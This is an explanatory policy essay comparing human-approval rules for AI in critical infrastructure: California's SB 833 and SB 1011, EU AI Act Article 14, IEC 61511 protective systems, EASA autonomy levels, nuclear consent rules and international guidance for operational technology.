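CalMatters' *SB 833*, which tracks changes to the bill's wording, shows that the first version declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing any plan on critical infrastructure. A later version instead required prior approval, but exempted existing automated systems critical to state infrastructure if an immediate pause for human oversight would destabilise them.

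The July 2025 version had a broader exception. If an agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency had to review the system's actions periodically instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) describes this as flexibility to suit each agency's circumstances.

Some exception was necessary, because a fault like the failed reflux pump can leave an operator only a few minutes to review a plan. But the earlier exception covered only existing systems, and only if a pause would destabilise them. The later one also covered new systems, and it applied whenever approval would be substantially disruptive. Approval disrupts almost any software that makes a decision every five minutes, even if the plant could safely wait an hour for each decision.

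The exception also seems to apply to a whole system. If the same software starts spare pumps and vents gas, an agency that couldn't wait for approval to start the pumps could also stop requiring approval to vent the gas.

The agency's own staff would have decided whether the exception applied, without needing anyone else's agreement. The bill set no interval for the periodic reviews. An agency that reviewed a month of actions might find a pattern of errors and correct the software, but it couldn't undo an irreversible action. Someone would still have had to monitor the system in real time, so the result would have resembled management by exception, but the bill didn't explicitly give that person the power to override the system.

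The bill would have required agencies to assess each system every year for compliance, performance and safety, and to send a summary to the state's Department of Technology. It would also have required oversight staff to take annual training. It would not have required agencies to measure how many bad plans their reviewers caught or how many good ones the reviewers rejected.

### Why SB 833 stopped

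The approval requirement met little open opposition. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records that the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in June 2025. Industry groups led by TechNet mainly objected to a separate duty to report AI incidents, which McNerney agreed to remove. The Assembly's privacy committee then approved the bill 15–0.

Cost was a more obvious problem. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might together have to spend tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services expected to need six full-time staff, at about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards. The state fire agency already used human oversight for its AI tools but couldn't estimate the cost.

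It was also unclear how many systems the bill would cover. The Department of Technology had surveyed state bodies about a related category, high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said they had none. The privacy committee found this hard to reconcile with the state's broad use of AI.

The bill stalled in the appropriations committee in August 2025. A year later, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) listed it as held in committee, without giving a reason. The *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties, called the bills held at that month's hearings effectively dead. The legislature ended its session on 1 September, according to RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026).

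### SB 1011 and the power grid

DiFeliciantonio's *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (2026) reported in February 2026 that McNerney had meanwhile tried again with SB 1011, a bill on electricity and gas utilities. The bill covered private utilities as well as public ones, and its first version was stricter than SB 833. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), a utility could not use a high-risk automated decision system unless a person reviewed and approved its output. If the output amounted to an engineering decision, that person had to be a licensed engineer. Utilities also had to run each system in a test mode for 18 months, or a different period set by the regulator, with a person approving every change.

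The definition of "high-risk" was broad enough to include equipment that has to act faster than a person can approve. The committee's analysis gave the examples of valves that shut off gas after an earthquake and automatic reclosers, which cut power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault was temporary. Requiring approval of every output might have prevented utilities from using this equipment, which is meant to reduce injuries and fires.

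In April, legislators replaced most of the bill. The new version told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities, to adopt standards for AI by 2028. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) lists four conditions that these standards had to guarantee for reviewers:

- relevant expertise in the operation that the AI affects
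- enough information, time and access to data to evaluate its output
- authority to reject, modify or defer the output without suffering for it
- no workflow, performance target or pressure that makes rejection impractical

Utilities also had to show that they employed enough reviewers to keep the review from becoming a formality. These conditions address many of the problems described earlier, such as overloaded queues, uninformative prompts and operators blamed for plans they couldn't realistically refuse. But they cover the circumstances of the review rather than its results, and a reviewer with expertise, time and authority can still miss a bad plan.

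GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows that legislators removed the four conditions on 18 May, less than a month after adding them. The bill still told the commission to require human approval for uses of AI that were high risk, safety sensitive or likely to have a material operational impact. It also required enough staff for "meaningful" review. The commission would have had to decide what these terms meant in practice. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) suggested that the commission might need to judge each use separately, so that the rules didn't obstruct AI that improves safety.

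Labour unions sponsored the bill. McNerney argued that AI errors could damage equipment, cut off thousands of customers or endanger lives, and that workers needed protection from losing their jobs. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but it is separate from safety, since an approval requirement can preserve an engineer's job even if the engineer catches no errors.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition of AI would cover decades-old technology, such as systems for managing outages and controlling power plants. The Southern California Public Power Authority, which represents publicly owned utilities, didn't want the state commission's standards extended to utilities under local control. It also complained that these utilities would have to write an AI policy even if they didn't use AI.

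McNerney had the bill moved to the Senate's inactive file on 28 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), which gives no reason. Neither of his bills became law.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is in force, but its rule on human oversight doesn't apply yet, and it doesn't generally require approval of each action. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

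- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A designer could meet these requirements with an approval gate, a veto window or direct execution with a good override. The Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could argue that a particularly dangerous action needs prior approval, but this would have to be argued case by case.

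A stop button also does less in a plant than the wording suggests, because it halts the software without correcting the fault. If an operator halts the planning agent just after the reflux pump fails, the agent may be in a safe state while the column is still heading for a shutdown.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera, Article 14 prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

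A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. The reviewer in the expected-harm example catches 60% of bad plans and rejects 10% of good ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve a plan, they catch 84% of the bad plans but reject 19% of the good ones. If they always make the same mistakes, the second adds only delay and cost.

Much infrastructure software may fall outside Article 14. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that an infrastructure system counts as high-risk only if its provider intends it as a "safety component" and it meets other conditions. The category covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants. The Commission describes a second route to high-risk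 status, through product-safety law, which might cover some plant equipment.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

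There is also no settled way to check that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers have training. Testing whether they notice a bad decision in time would take an experiment with planted errors, and Article 14 doesn't specify how many they must catch.

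### Protective systems that act without approval

Process-safety standards do almost the opposite of requiring human approval for every action. IEC 61511 is the main international standard for protective instruments in chemical plants and refineries. Under it, the people who analyse a plant's hazards decide in advance which dangers need an automatic safety function, such as closing a feed valve when the pressure reaches a limit. The equipment then acts without human approval.

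Under the standard, staff still need authorisation to bypass a safety function, and after a trip the equipment normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it. Delaying a bypass or restart is usually safer than going ahead with it.

It also requires much more precise evidence than the California bills or Article 14 do. For example, a safety integrity level 2 function that acts only occasionally must fail, on average, on less than one demand in 100. The plant must test the function regularly to show that it still performs as designed.

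An approval step would undo much of this reliability. Suppose an interlock fails once in 200 demands, and a new law requires an operator to approve each trip. If operators fail to respond in time once in ten demands, as analysts often assume for alarms, the combined chance of failure is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 ≈ 10.5%.

The interlock would then fail about 21 times as often as before. A general approval law therefore needs an explicit exemption for protective equipment. The first version of SB 1011 had no such exemption.

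### Levels of authority in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, classifies AI into six levels by how authority is divided between the person and the machine.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
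| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

An approval gate probably fits level 2A best, because the user keeps full authority while the machine does the work. At level 2B, the user may have to correct a decision after the machine has acted on it. The paper gives detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2, so it doesn't yet explain how to justify more autonomous systems.

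Under EASA's guidance on evidence, the system should explain its output well enough, and at the right time, for the user to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. Developers are also expected to evaluate the design from the user's side. This guidance is more relevant to whether a pilot could spot a bad plan than a simple requirement for a human in the loop, though EASA sets no minimum share of bad plans that pilots must catch.

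### Consent in nuclear control rooms

US reactor regulations have long combined automatic protection with a requirement for human consent. The protection system must start automatically when needed to keep the fuel within its limits. Otherwise, only licensed operators may handle the controls that directly change the reactor's power. Others may operate equipment that could affect the power indirectly, but only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

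The rule's logic would easily extend to AI agents, although it was not written for them. If software proposed changing the flow of water to the reactor, a licensed operator would have to know about it and agree first. Defining AI caused a lot of trouble for SB 1011, but this rule doesn't need a definition because the consent requirement depends on what the action could do to the reactor.

Nuclear regulators have been more tentative about AI itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan describes uses ranging from AI that offers insights, to AI that operates under human supervision, to full autonomy. The Commission expects more autonomous uses to need closer regulatory scrutiny. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles that also take into account how serious an AI failure would be. Neither document sets a general rule that a person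 must approve each action.

Simulator trials are a good way for the nuclear industry to gather evidence about approval gates. Reactor operators need a licence and regular retraining, and plants use these trials to validate response times. To test an approval gate as well, the trials would have to include some wrong plans for crews to review.

### International guidance on AI in industrial control

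In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries jointly published non-binding principles for using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The principles hold people ultimately responsible for safety and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

The agencies recommend keeping a person involved in important decisions and monitoring the AI once it is running, but they don't list which actions need prior approval. They advise owners to test AI systems before relying on them, watch for unusual behaviour and have a way to continue without the AI if it fails. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills they need to take over.

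An owner could follow all of this advice and still not know how often the operators approve a bad plan. But the advice suggests a sensible division of authority for the failed pump. A language model could propose starting the spare, the operator would decide whether to start it, and the interlock would still shut the plant down without waiting for either.
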